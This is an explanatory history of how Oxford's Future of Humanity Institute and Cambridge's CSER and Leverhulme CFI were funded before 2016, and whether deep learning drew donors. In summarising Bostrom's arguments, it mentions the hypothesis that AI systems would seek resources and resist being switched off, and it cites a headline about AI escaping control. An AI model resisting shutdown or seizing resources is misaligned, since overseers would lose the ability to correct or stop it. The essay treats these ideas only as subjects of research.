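# The Founding of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Funding of the UK's Existential-Risk Centres

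## Three centres, their funders and what counts as a stated reason

Between 2005 and 2016 the universities of Oxford and Cambridge gained three research centres that study the long-run future of humanity, the future of artificial intelligence (AI), or both. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and, from 2016, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Most of their money came from outside the universities, from individual donors, an insurer, charitable foundations and public research funders. Much of it arrived in 2015 or soon after, when a technique called deep learning had begun to change what computers could do. The timing suggests that deep learning may have attracted the money, but checking this requires finding out what each funder said it was paying for, which is harder than finding out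 how much it paid.

### The three centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The institute described itself as a group of philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists working on "big-picture questions for human civilization". *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a member of its staff, says that the early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement and that the institute came to focus on AI indirectly. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew it and became his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, so its turn towards AI was under way before the deep-learning results that made the subject fashionable. It kept working on other dangers, including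 pandemics, until it closed in 2024.

CSER began in 2012 as a proposal by Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. An early University of Cambridge article on the plan lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as possible sources of "extinction-level" risk, though most of the article is about AI. For about three years the centre had founders and advisers but no research team. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. CSER studies biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of what it calls extreme technological risk, meaning catastrophes that new technologies might cause.

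Unlike the other two centres, CFI has AI as its whole subject. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, announced a grant of up to £10 million on 3 December 2015, and the centre opened in October 2016 with Price as its director. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), a notice published the day of the announcement, the proposal was developed at CSER and at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, but CFI would be a stand-alone centre. Its partners were the Oxford Martin School (FHI's parent body at Oxford), Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. In the same notice, Price gives the centre's aim as ensuring "that we humans make the best of the opportunities of artificial intelligence". That aim includes many topics unrelated to extinction, such as whether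 machine-learning systems treat people fairly and how AI affects democracy.

FHI and CSER formally covered every existential risk and CFI covered every aspect of AI, but the same people moved between them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was an administrator at FHI, became CSER's founding executive director, and then developed the CFI proposal with Price. This overlap makes the funding record harder to interpret. If similar sentences about AI appear around several grants, the same few applicants may have written them.

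### Existential risk, human-level AI and superintelligence

FHI used "existential risk" to mean a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. The second half includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. There are also looser versions. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the species, while CSER says it aims to reduce the risk of extinction "or civilizational collapse".

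Human-level AI means a machine that does about as well as a person across the whole range of intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess. It has no agreed test. Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller, surveying AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Superintelligence is Bostrom's word for an intellect that far exceeds people in nearly every field.

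The argument that leads from human-level AI to superintelligence is old. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Good, who had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, causing an "intelligence explosion". Price and Tallinn relied on the same idea in 2012, according to the University of Cambridge article, and added an argument about hardware. They argued that biology has already produced thinking matter in a container the size of a skull, so the complexity required has a fixed ceiling. Computing power was doubling about every two years, and they thought it would be irresponsible to assume that it would never reach that ceiling. Faster chips are little evidence that anyone knows what program to run on them. But no step in the argument depends on a particular way of building AI, so a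 donor could accept it and fund research on it without having heard of deep learning.

### Deep learning, and what a funder could have known by the end of 2015

Deep learning is a way for a computer to learn a task from examples. The program is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result. At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. During training, the computer compares each output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. After millions of corrections, the network can often handle new examples. Deep learning is attractive in practice because engineers no longer have to work out by hand which features of a photograph or a sentence matter.

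Deep learning was decades old, but the results that won over most of the field came within a few years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. In late 2013 the London company DeepMind showed a network that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and Google bought the company a few weeks later. A fuller version, published in *Nature* in February 2015, performed at about the level of a professional games tester on more than half of 49 games. During 2014 groups at Google and in Montreal built networks that translated whole sentences. Early in 2015 a Microsoft team got its ImageNet error just under 5 per cent, slightly better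 than the usual estimate for a human. A well-informed trustee or donor could have known all this by December 2015. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had also beaten a professional Go player, Fan Hui, that October, the result that made deep learning famous with the general public, but the company did not disclose the match until 27 January 2016, eight weeks after the Leverhulme announcement. AlphaGo therefore played no part in that award or in any earlier one, unless someone had heard privately.

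### How such centres find their money

A British university normally pays its professors, provides rooms and administers the accounts. Price's chair, for instance, existed before either of the Cambridge centres. But universities seldom pay for a whole team of researchers in a new subject, so somebody has to raise that money.

Academic research is usually funded by project grants, which pay for a defined piece of work with defined results. The European Union funded FHI's first major project, on human enhancement, in this way from 2006 to 2008. The drawback is that centres can drift away from the work they consider most relevant. Sandberg reproduces an old comment from someone at the institute, explaining that without unrestricted funds "we have to chase academic funding pots" and so do less relevant work. A centre's publications are therefore a poor guide to what its researchers most wanted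 to study, and a project grant may show only that a funder wanted the project.

Gifts from individuals come with fewer restrictions. Seed funding, such as Tallinn's donation to establish CSER, is a small early gift that pays for setting up an organisation and applying to larger funders. General support is money the recipient may spend as it judges best. Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving, later gave FHI general support. A donor who gives general support is backing an organisation and its people, so the recorded reasons tend to concern their quality as well as the subject they work on.

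The Leverhulme Trust works differently again. The University of Worcester's *The Leverhulme Trust* explains that all its awards are in "responsive mode", meaning that applicants choose the topic and research design. Guidance at the University of Manchester adds that the Trust does not usually set themes and decides on quality, significance and originality. The competition for research centres followed the same rule, as Smith (2017) reported no restrictions on subject when a second round opened. The Trust therefore did not seek out a centre on AI. Applicants proposed the subject, and any reasons the Trust had for favouring AI could only have affected how it compared bids.

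Large centres often use a hub-and-spokes arrangement, in which one university leads and receives the grant while funded groups work at others. Academics preparing bids did not know whether the Trust wanted this. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a university research officer recalls being asked, "Will Leverhulme want a 'hub and spoke' model?" CFI adopted the model, with Cambridge as the hub, so a single award produced several announcements, each written by a different beneficiary.

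### Whose words, and how near the decision

A stated reason, in the strict sense, is one that the funder gives for a grant in its own text. Six kinds of document are relevant to these reasons, some more closely connected to the funding decision than others.

The call for bids is the closest source to the funder's own reasons, because the funder writes it before any applicant can influence the wording. In its newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) asked for research "of the greatest originality" and for "disruptive" thinking on a topic that mattered to contemporary societies, without mentioning AI. Such a call gives the criteria but does not explain why one bid beat another. The funder also writes the award notice, but does so after the choice, and may borrow from the winner's application to describe the winner. A funder's write-up, the longer explanation that Open Philanthropy publishes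 for many of its grants, usually contains far more reasoning than either. It ranks below them only because its writers already have a decision to justify.

A grantee's press release is less direct evidence of the funder's reasons, as the CFI award shows. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* presents the centre as a response to the Trust's call for thinking "capable of creating a step-change in our understanding". In the newsletter, the step-change was to be "in the field", and transforming understanding was a separate clause. Cambridge may have had another version of the call, and the difference is harmless here, but it is a reason to take the funder's words from the funder's own documents. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom welcomed "Leverhulme's decision to support this fledgling field".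 That is a grantee's reading of the decision, and it makes the Trust sound as if it had picked a field, which its rules did not require. Newspaper reports have the same problem. Mizroch (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics a New Focus at Cambridge University*, called the centre the latest sign of rising concern about AI's effects, from lost jobs to human survival. He may have been right about the mood, but this is his explanation rather than the Trust's.

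Later recollections deserve the least weight as evidence of a donor's reasons, though they may be all there is when the donor left nothing in writing. FHI owed its start to James Martin, a writer on computing who made a very large donation to Oxford in 2005. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats a story that Bostrom sat beside Martin at a donors' dinner, but says that after twenty years "the details are hazy". Sandberg recalls that Martin believed this was a "make or break century". That is probably a fair account of Martin's outlook, but it is a grantee's memory, written down long after the gift.

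### Sorting the reasons

The reasons a funder gives in its own words fall into three groups. Some concern a specific advance in machine learning, such as better image recognition or a program that teaches itself to play video games. Some concern the promise or dangers of AI in general, with no reference to anything that had recently changed. Others, such as originality, the quality of the people or the neglect of a question, could apply to research on any subject. If a text contains reasons from more than one group, each counts.

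The reasons given in the Leverhulme Trust's call do not depend on AI. When it announced the result a year later, the Leverhulme Trust (2016) referred to AI only in general terms, writing that CFI would develop "a new interdisciplinary research field on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence". Specific advances appear in Cambridge's press release, where Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher and CFI's deputy director, said that machines had reached near-human ability at recognising images, translating and driving cars. If a trustee had written this, it would be good evidence that deep learning figured in the decision, even without the term. The evidence would be stronger for images than for the other two, since the driverless cars of 2015 also relied heavily on laser sensors and detailed maps, and Google's public translation service did not begin its move to neural networks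 until late 2016. But because the statement came from an applicant, it shows what Cambridge thought worth saying rather than why the Trust made its decision.

The distinction between funder and applicant is hard to apply to CSER, because Tallinn was both a founder and a donor. His 2012 statements about AI count as a funder's reason for his own gift but not for anyone else's, even where later donors heard the same argument from him.

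Trustees and donors also discuss their reasons in private, and motives that nobody wrote down can't be classified. A one-sentence notice would probably leave out deep learning even if the board had discussed little else, so its absence from a short document is only weak evidence that it played no part. Its absence from a long explanation of a grant is rather stronger evidence. Funders' texts also can't rule out an indirect influence. Progress in machine learning may have persuaded academics to propose a centre on AI, or persuaded their university to back the bid, and a funder could then have chosen that bid purely for its originality. The funder's stated reasons would truthfully have nothing to do with deep learning, even though the proposal might not have existed without it.

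## How the Future of Humanity Institute was funded before 2015

FHI secured more than half of its early funding before deep learning had convinced most AI researchers, let alone donors. Its accounts therefore give a rough idea of how much such a centre could raise without the appeal of deep learning. It survived on roughly £4.4 million over a decade, plus some academic grants, and much of the money paid for work on subjects other than AI.

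### James Martin's gift

In June 2005 James Martin gave the University of Oxford £60 million for a new interdisciplinary school, according to Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005). Later accounts put the gift at more than £70 million, probably because of exchange rates. In 2009 the news site edie reported it as US$100 million and converted that to £71 million.

Asterisk reports that Nick Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and took his case to the university's development office. In *The Misfit Prodigy*'s account of the donors' dinner, Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

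The reasons Martin gave in public were broader. In 2005 he complained that university researchers had become too specialised. Physics Today gave global warming and shorter working hours as examples of the threats and opportunities the new school would consider. Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* describes the same worry, that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to tackle big questions. In 2009 he offered to match others' donations to the school, saying that despite the credit crunch "we need to safeguard a future for the generations that follow us". Newman's *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (2010) reported that thirty donors, including George Soros, matched his $50 million within a year.

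Sandberg attributes to Martin the idea of a "make or break century", which fits these statements. He adds that Martin saw the century's challenges as interwoven, which would explain why Martin wanted to fund a group that belonged to no single discipline. None of these reasons depends on AI, and in 2005 Martin would have seen hardly any progress in deep learning. Within the school, FHI's job was to look out for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes worked on more specific ones.

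### Living on academic grants

FHI received only a small part of Martin's gift. The school paid it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, a little under £190,000 a year. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014) records that a researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year with bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of the administration. At those rates the school's money would have covered two or three researchers and left little or nothing for the director, Bostrom. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides him.

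Academic grants had to make up the difference. The first major one paid for the European Union's ENHANCE project on human enhancement. FHI and its neighbour, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled the part on cognitive enhancement (drugs and other methods for improving memory or concentration). The researchers delivered what the EU had paid for and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants rather than the institute's aims. The pressure also affected hiring, because outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels and FHI had to choose people whose work other academics would recognise.

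Private donors contributed a little money. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation as donors in 2008–2009, and about ten private donations over 2008–2010.

Even in April 2014, when the annual budget had reached about £700,000, FHI was not secure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed it day to day, told Beckstead that two large projects supplied more than 80 per cent of the money and that no grant was guaranteed beyond April 2016. FHI had about £100,000 in reserve, having recently drawn on its savings to pay two researchers who were between grants. About eighteen months earlier it had advertised a job, found four people it wanted, and been able to afford one. Bostrom and the AI researcher Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, but the other researchers were still under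 what Ó hÉigeartaigh called fairly substantial constraints from their funders. (Beckstead worked at FHI himself, and warned readers that he might have asked easy questions.)

### What the accounts add up to

The fullest figures are in a footnote to Sandberg's history. The shares below are calculated from his amounts.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 30% |
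| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 27% |
| A private donor to the same programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | 5% |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 21% |
| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |
| Total | | £4.385m | 100% |

Sandberg gives the split as 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The amounts work out to 57, 21 and 22 per cent. It isn't clear whether he counts the £225,000 as part of the technology programme or whether the £760,000 already includes it, but the shares round to 60/20/20 either way.

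More importantly, the split includes no academic grants, although the EU paid for FHI's first major project. The Uehiro Centre may have held that money, or Sandberg may have counted only what he regarded as core funding. He also omits a Leverhulme Trust grant for research on population ethics, which FHI had won by April 2014. That grant paid for the philosopher Toby Ord, some of his colleague Hilary Greaves's time, and a new researcher, so the Trust was supporting FHI's work well before it chose to fund a centre on AI. Although the split supposedly runs to 2016, it leaves out the large awards of 2015. The Martin School was clearly the main funder in these years, but its share of FHI's total spending must have been below 60 per cent.

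The school's two grants totalled £2.5 million, and FHI had secured both by 2011, a year before deep learning's breakthrough in the ImageNet contest. The second grant paid for a programme, directed by Bostrom, to study "long-range technological change" and the social effects of "future transformative technologies". This remit could include AI but did not mention it. The programme's best-known result was a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of American jobs might be at risk from automation. Their study drew on recent progress in machine learning, but it appeared two years after the school committed the money.

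The Oxford Martin School dates the end of its direct funding to 2012 in *The Future of Humanity Institute* but to 2015 in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Both dates are probably right, because the founding grant ran out in 2012 and the technology programme seems to have continued until August 2015.

Alexander Tamas, a technology investor, is the only donor in the records before 2014 who clearly paid for work on AI safety. He funded Dewey's fellowship until the summer of 2015. He may also be the private donor behind the £225,000, which would have paid for three or four years of a researcher's time, though Sandberg doesn't name that donor. Neither Sandberg nor Beckstead reports why Tamas gave. If he was responding to deep learning, he would be the only early FHI funder who clearly was, and his money would make up about a twentieth of the total in the table.

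### An insurer's £0.9 million

FHI announced its collaboration with Amlin on 30 May 2013. Amlin wanted help with catastrophe models, the programs that insurers use to estimate losses from events such as hurricanes. The new funding was unrelated to AI, although it came just as deep learning was becoming prominent.

Much of the industry relies on the same few models. If a shared model underestimates hurricane damage, the insurers using it all charge too little and hold too little capital, and one storm can bankrupt many of them together. If the mistake is in one insurer's private model, that insurer loses money and its competitors can absorb the business. Sharing models therefore creates a systemic risk, which threatens a whole market rather than one firm. Shared assumptions had already gone badly wrong at banks in 2007 and 2008.

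*FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (Oxford Martin School, 2013) quotes Simon Beale, Amlin's chief underwriting officer, as saying that the industry would "benefit significantly from a better understanding of systemic risk", particularly in decision-making and modelling. Amlin, the funder, thus stated its reason explicitly on the day of the announcement, and the reason makes commercial sense.

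Amlin paid for three full-time researchers and a project leader for three years. Its £0.9 million averaged £300,000 a year, more than 40 per cent of the budget Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in 2014. The partners published a white paper in November 2015, written with volunteers from among 30 researchers and practitioners, according to Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). They also produced a system for scoring how much systemic risk a firm's modelling creates. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another Oxford institute.

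### When FHI turned to AI

FHI's researchers had been thinking about AI from the beginning. In a 1997 paper, written before the institute existed, Bostrom estimated that computers would become powerful enough for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024. AI was also one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early American writer on the dangers of AI, spoke. But according to Sandberg, AI was not yet a core part of the institute's academic research.

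FHI's research shifted toward catastrophic risks and AI between 2009 and 2012. The AI chapter of the book Bostrom began in 2009 was outgrowing the rest. By 2010 the work on cognitive enhancement was ending, partly because the researchers had decided that enhancement would matter less over the next few years than catastrophic risks and AI. That year Stuart Armstrong wrote an FHI technical report on making an AI system indifferent to certain facts about the world, one of the institute's earliest attempts at a technical safety method.

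The January 2011 conference was the first of two called Winter Intelligence. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk, and the organisers handed out an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Armstrong in September 2011, according to Timelines Wiki, and Dewey in 2012, both to work on AI safety.

FHI held a second Winter Intelligence Conference in December 2012, alongside the annual academic meeting on artificial general intelligence (AI as versatile as a person). Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* describes it as the largest conference on that subject and its effects that Europe had yet seen. FHI was already organising the conference before the ImageNet contest ended, about two months earlier, so it was not a reaction to the result. The Internet Archive first saved a copy of the conference website on 15 August 2012.

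FHI therefore turned to AI before the result that won most of the field over to deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton's group had been using deep networks to improve speech recognition since about 2009, which might have impressed someone following the research closely. Hassabis could have been a link between that research and FHI. UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a notice for one of his talks, describes DeepMind as combining deep learning with neuroscience and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. But the notice dates from May 2014, more than three years after he spoke in Oxford. By the time of the Oxford talk, Bostrom had been working on the book for at least a year and had a manuscript to show people.

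Sandberg instead attributes the change of direction to Bostrom's discovery that controlling a superintelligent machine was a deeper problem than he had expected. Sandberg says that progress in machine learning in the 2010s surprised even people in the field, and he treats it as partly vindicating a choice FHI had already made. This is a flattering account by a member of the institute, but the dates support it.

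### What *Superintelligence* argued from

Bostrom's book, which came out in the summer of 2014, considers several routes to superintelligence rather than starting from a particular technology. He discusses AI programs, brains copied into software, biological improvement of people, links between brains and computers, and better-organised groups. To estimate when human-level AI might arrive, he relies on surveys of experts, whose combined median answer was a 50% chance by 2040.

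He then asks how quickly a machine would improve once it was close to human level, and answers with a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Jack Good's intelligence explosion corresponds to the case where the machine itself supplies most of the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement is much harder than the last, growth can slow. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for forecasting.

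To argue that a fast machine could be dangerous, Bostrom needs two further claims, which he had set out in a 2012 paper. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very clever machine won't necessarily be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with quite different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources or protection from being switched off. A machine could therefore come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

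This argument barely depends on deep learning. Bostrom's survey of AI's history describes neural networks as one technique among several, and the two theses would apply equally to a program written by hand.

Arguments this general leave out how engineers actually build AI, which may affect how dangerous it is. Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, made this criticism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many tasks don't need a single agent with its own goals, and that companies were more likely to build collections of specialised AI services. These services could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence without some of the dangers Bostrom described. Drexler's criticism was about which risks to expect, so a donor who accepted it would not necessarily have been less willing to support FHI.

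### Whether the book brought in the money

Sandberg writes that FHI's funding levels "increased substantially" after the success of *Superintelligence*, and the timing is right. He then lists $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants programme, €2 million from the European Research Council and two larger grants from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and 2018. The European grant, however, was for research on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty and whether anything works better than the precautionary principle, a much wider subject than AI. Bostrom's fame may still have helped him win it.

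FHI had also been growing before the book appeared. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in his CV that between 2011 and 2015 he increased the full-time staff from 5 to 16 and more than doubled the annual budget. CVs are written to impress, and he doesn't deserve all the credit for this growth, but the numbers are plausible. In April 2014, three months before publication, he told Beckstead that FHI's budget paid for 12 staff. If the two counts are comparable, about seven of the eleven additional posts came before the book. Both counts come from Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they don't confirm each other, but Sandberg's account of three researchers and a director in the early years makes a starting point of five believable. The Martin School's technology programme and Amlin could have paid for most of the growth before the book.

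Publication did not immediately solve FHI's money problems either. On 26 September 2014, in *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money*, Dewey (2014) appealed to readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI. He wrote that many of them misunderstood FHI's finances, and that belonging to an ancient university "does not guarantee funding or long-term stability". Five days later, in *Thanks* (2014), the Future of Humanity Institute acknowledged a contribution from a donor called Investling Group but did not state the amount.

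The larger sums began in 2015, by which time the effect of Bostrom's book is hard to separate from that of deep learning. Google had bought DeepMind about six months before the book's publication, and *Nature* published the fuller Atari results about seven months after it. A donor reading Bostrom that winter might have found his reasoning persuasive in itself, or taken it seriously because machines were suddenly learning to do things that had seemed far off. In the second case, deep learning would have increased FHI's income by bringing readers to a book whose argument didn't depend on it.

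## How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk found its money, 2012–2015

CSER had no benefactor like James Martin. Its founders announced the centre before looking for money, and almost three years passed before their first researchers arrived. During those years, deep learning went from winning an image-recognition contest to playing video games as well as people. If this progress was attracting donors to Cambridge, what they funded should show some evidence of it.

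### From a taxi to a press release

In the summer of 2011, shortly before taking up his chair at Cambridge, Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn. In his *New York Times* essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price knew the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone with a successful career in software. He also knew Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College, who had been warning about dangerous technologies for years. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between the two men.

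According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price and Rees then arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up a centre. Its website went up in June 2012, some months before the ImageNet result, so they can't have got the idea from that result.

CSER launched publicly in November 2012, when the University of Cambridge published an article describing it as a "new centre" that the three men had come together "to propose". The word "propose" was accurate, because they had reputation but neither a research centre nor long-term funding. Price worried that serious researchers would avoid the subject because it sounded like science fiction, and he hoped Cambridge's name would make it respectable. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined the advisory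 board. Price later told Hebden that the founders had picked very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

### What each founder feared

Judging by his published work, Rees worried most about biotechnology. He had campaigned for nuclear disarmament as a student, and in the 1980s he attended the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss weapons and security. He had also long pressed the university to engage with large policy questions, according to CSER's (2021) account of its tenth-anniversary panel. Hebden attributes the centre's early expansion into synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering to Rees's influence.

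AI had drawn Price in, but he was less gloomy about it than Tallinn. His essay argues that human intelligence is an accident of biology, constrained by limits such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain can use, and that it is the main reason people control their environment. If technology escapes those limits, intelligence will start to change after thousands of years at a fixed level, and Price saw no strong reason to be confident that people would fare well.

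Price knew that the weak point was the assumption that machines can get that far. He answered the objection that AI had a poor record by asking sceptics how far up the evolutionary ladder a machine could climb. If it could match a fish or an early mammal, what did biology do next that no machine could do? This is a good reply to someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, but it doesn't help predict when it will arrive, and Price conceded that working out how biology did it might be beyond us for the foreseeable future. He was writing in January 2013, about three months after the ImageNet contest. Someone won over by deep learning would probably have answered the complaint about AI's record by pointing to the recent results, but Price mentioned only that machines could drive cars.

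Tallinn cared about AI far more than any other risk. In an interview for Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018), he said of CSER's work on other dangers, "Those are really just gateway drugs." He hoped that people who came to the centre because of climate change, for example, would stay because of AI. He gave other risks somewhat more weight in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), where he ranked synthetic biology second among existential risks and dangers nobody has thought of yet third. Both interviews took place years after his gift to CSER, but they agree with what he told Price in the taxi. He is the only early donor to CSER who clearly said he gave because of AI.

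### Did DeepMind change Tallinn's mind?

Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, the company behind the Atari results. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a *Fortune* profile, that this investment "first ignited his concerns". If so, deep learning would have played a part in CSER's funding from the start.

The dates make this very unlikely. According to Popular Science, Tallinn came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007, then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings and spent most of a year reading them. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) dates their first meeting to March 2009. After the four-hour meeting, Tallinn gave $5,000 to Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). DeepMind did not exist until 2010. In a 2026 interview on the podcast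 Manifold, Tallinn said that he was "sold" by the end of the 2009 meeting, and that he had known DeepMind's Demis Hassabis since about 2011.

His stake in DeepMind was also smaller than some accounts suggest. He wrote, in a comment on a post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that he had missed the company's first funding round, and that his investment fund had joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent.

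Tallinn feared AI but invested in AI companies anyway. He told the Future of Life Institute that he did it partly so that he could "hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI". He also argued that a promising company will find money somewhere, and that someone investing his own money can forgo a profit that would be dangerous to pursue, whereas a venture-capital fund has a legal duty to maximise its clients' profits. In an earlier Manifold interview, he said he always stayed a small investor so as not to speed the companies up. But small investors have little say in what a company does, and by 2023 he was telling Semafor that his plan had failed.

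DeepMind may still have affected his giving. By the time he paid for CSER's first activities, he probably knew more about the company's progress than almost any other charitable donor, and that knowledge could have made an existing fear more urgent. But his public argument in 2012 relied on the growth of computing power and did not mention neural networks.

### Seed money and the European bid

Popular Science puts Tallinn's initial spending on CSER at close to $200,000, or roughly £125,000. At the costs FHI reported in 2014, that would have supported one researcher for about a year and a half. The founders instead used it to seek more funding. It paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time for writing grant applications. It also paid FHI for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's working week, which let FHI hire part-time help to replace him. CRASSH, the humanities centre that later helped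 develop the CFI proposal, hosted CSER.

A LessWrong reader asked why the founders didn't pay for the research themselves. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Price and Rees were not rich enough, and that Tallinn was already supporting FHI, MIRI and other organisations. He also thought that a centre with money from respected academic funders would look more reputable than one funded by its founders. CSER therefore had to write proposals that would appeal to academic reviewers, much as FHI had done in its early years.

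FHI had been involved since shortly after the launch, when Price asked whether the two groups could apply for grants together. It gave establishing CSER the highest priority. Its researchers valued the work CSER would do, expected a centre at Cambridge to make the whole field more respectable, and thought politicians and the public would listen to people like Rees and Price. FHI also stood to gain directly, because joint applications could bring money to Oxford.

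The first application, "A New Science of Existential Risk", went to the European Research Council in January 2013. Price, Rees and Nick Bostrom were among the lead applicants, along with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on obligations to future generations. The grant would have paid for a five-year research programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to hire a full team in the spring of 2014 if the bid succeeded. It got through the first two rounds but was not selected in the final one, though CSER reported that it "was highly ranked".

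Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers that the European bid had always been a long shot, since the applicants wanted a lot of money for something that wasn't a traditional academic discipline. He was speaking as an applicant, and the reviewers may have had other objections. The bid failed despite Bostrom's name and a year of striking results from neural networks. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council was also ranked highly but not funded. A smaller proposal, to pay a researcher to study the risks of cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere, also failed in 2014.

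### Living on gifts

Two private donors kept the centre going. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good. Victoria Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and had already worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. CSER announced their gifts in the same notice as the European failure, without giving the amounts. It said the money would cover another year of events, grant-writing, building a network of researchers and talking to the press.

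The notice doesn't include either donor's own reasons. CSER wrote that Wage supported "what his research suggests are the most important global causes", and thanked Elenowitz for supporting Cambridge's work on "emerging global challenges". These descriptions would fit a gift for almost any large problem. CSER didn't say that Wage ranked AI first, though he may well have, as many people in his circle did.

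The centre's activities in this period covered a broad range of risks. In February 2014 the founders gave a public lecture on surviving the century. Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) advertised it in *Existential Risk* as being about the dangers of "our own technological developments". The German government's scientific attaché approached CSER in October 2013, which led to a joint meeting in September 2014 and two further workshops, one on managing risk in biotechnology and the other on research into how flu spreads. Price told Hebden that the centre's European partners seemed most interested in biological risks.

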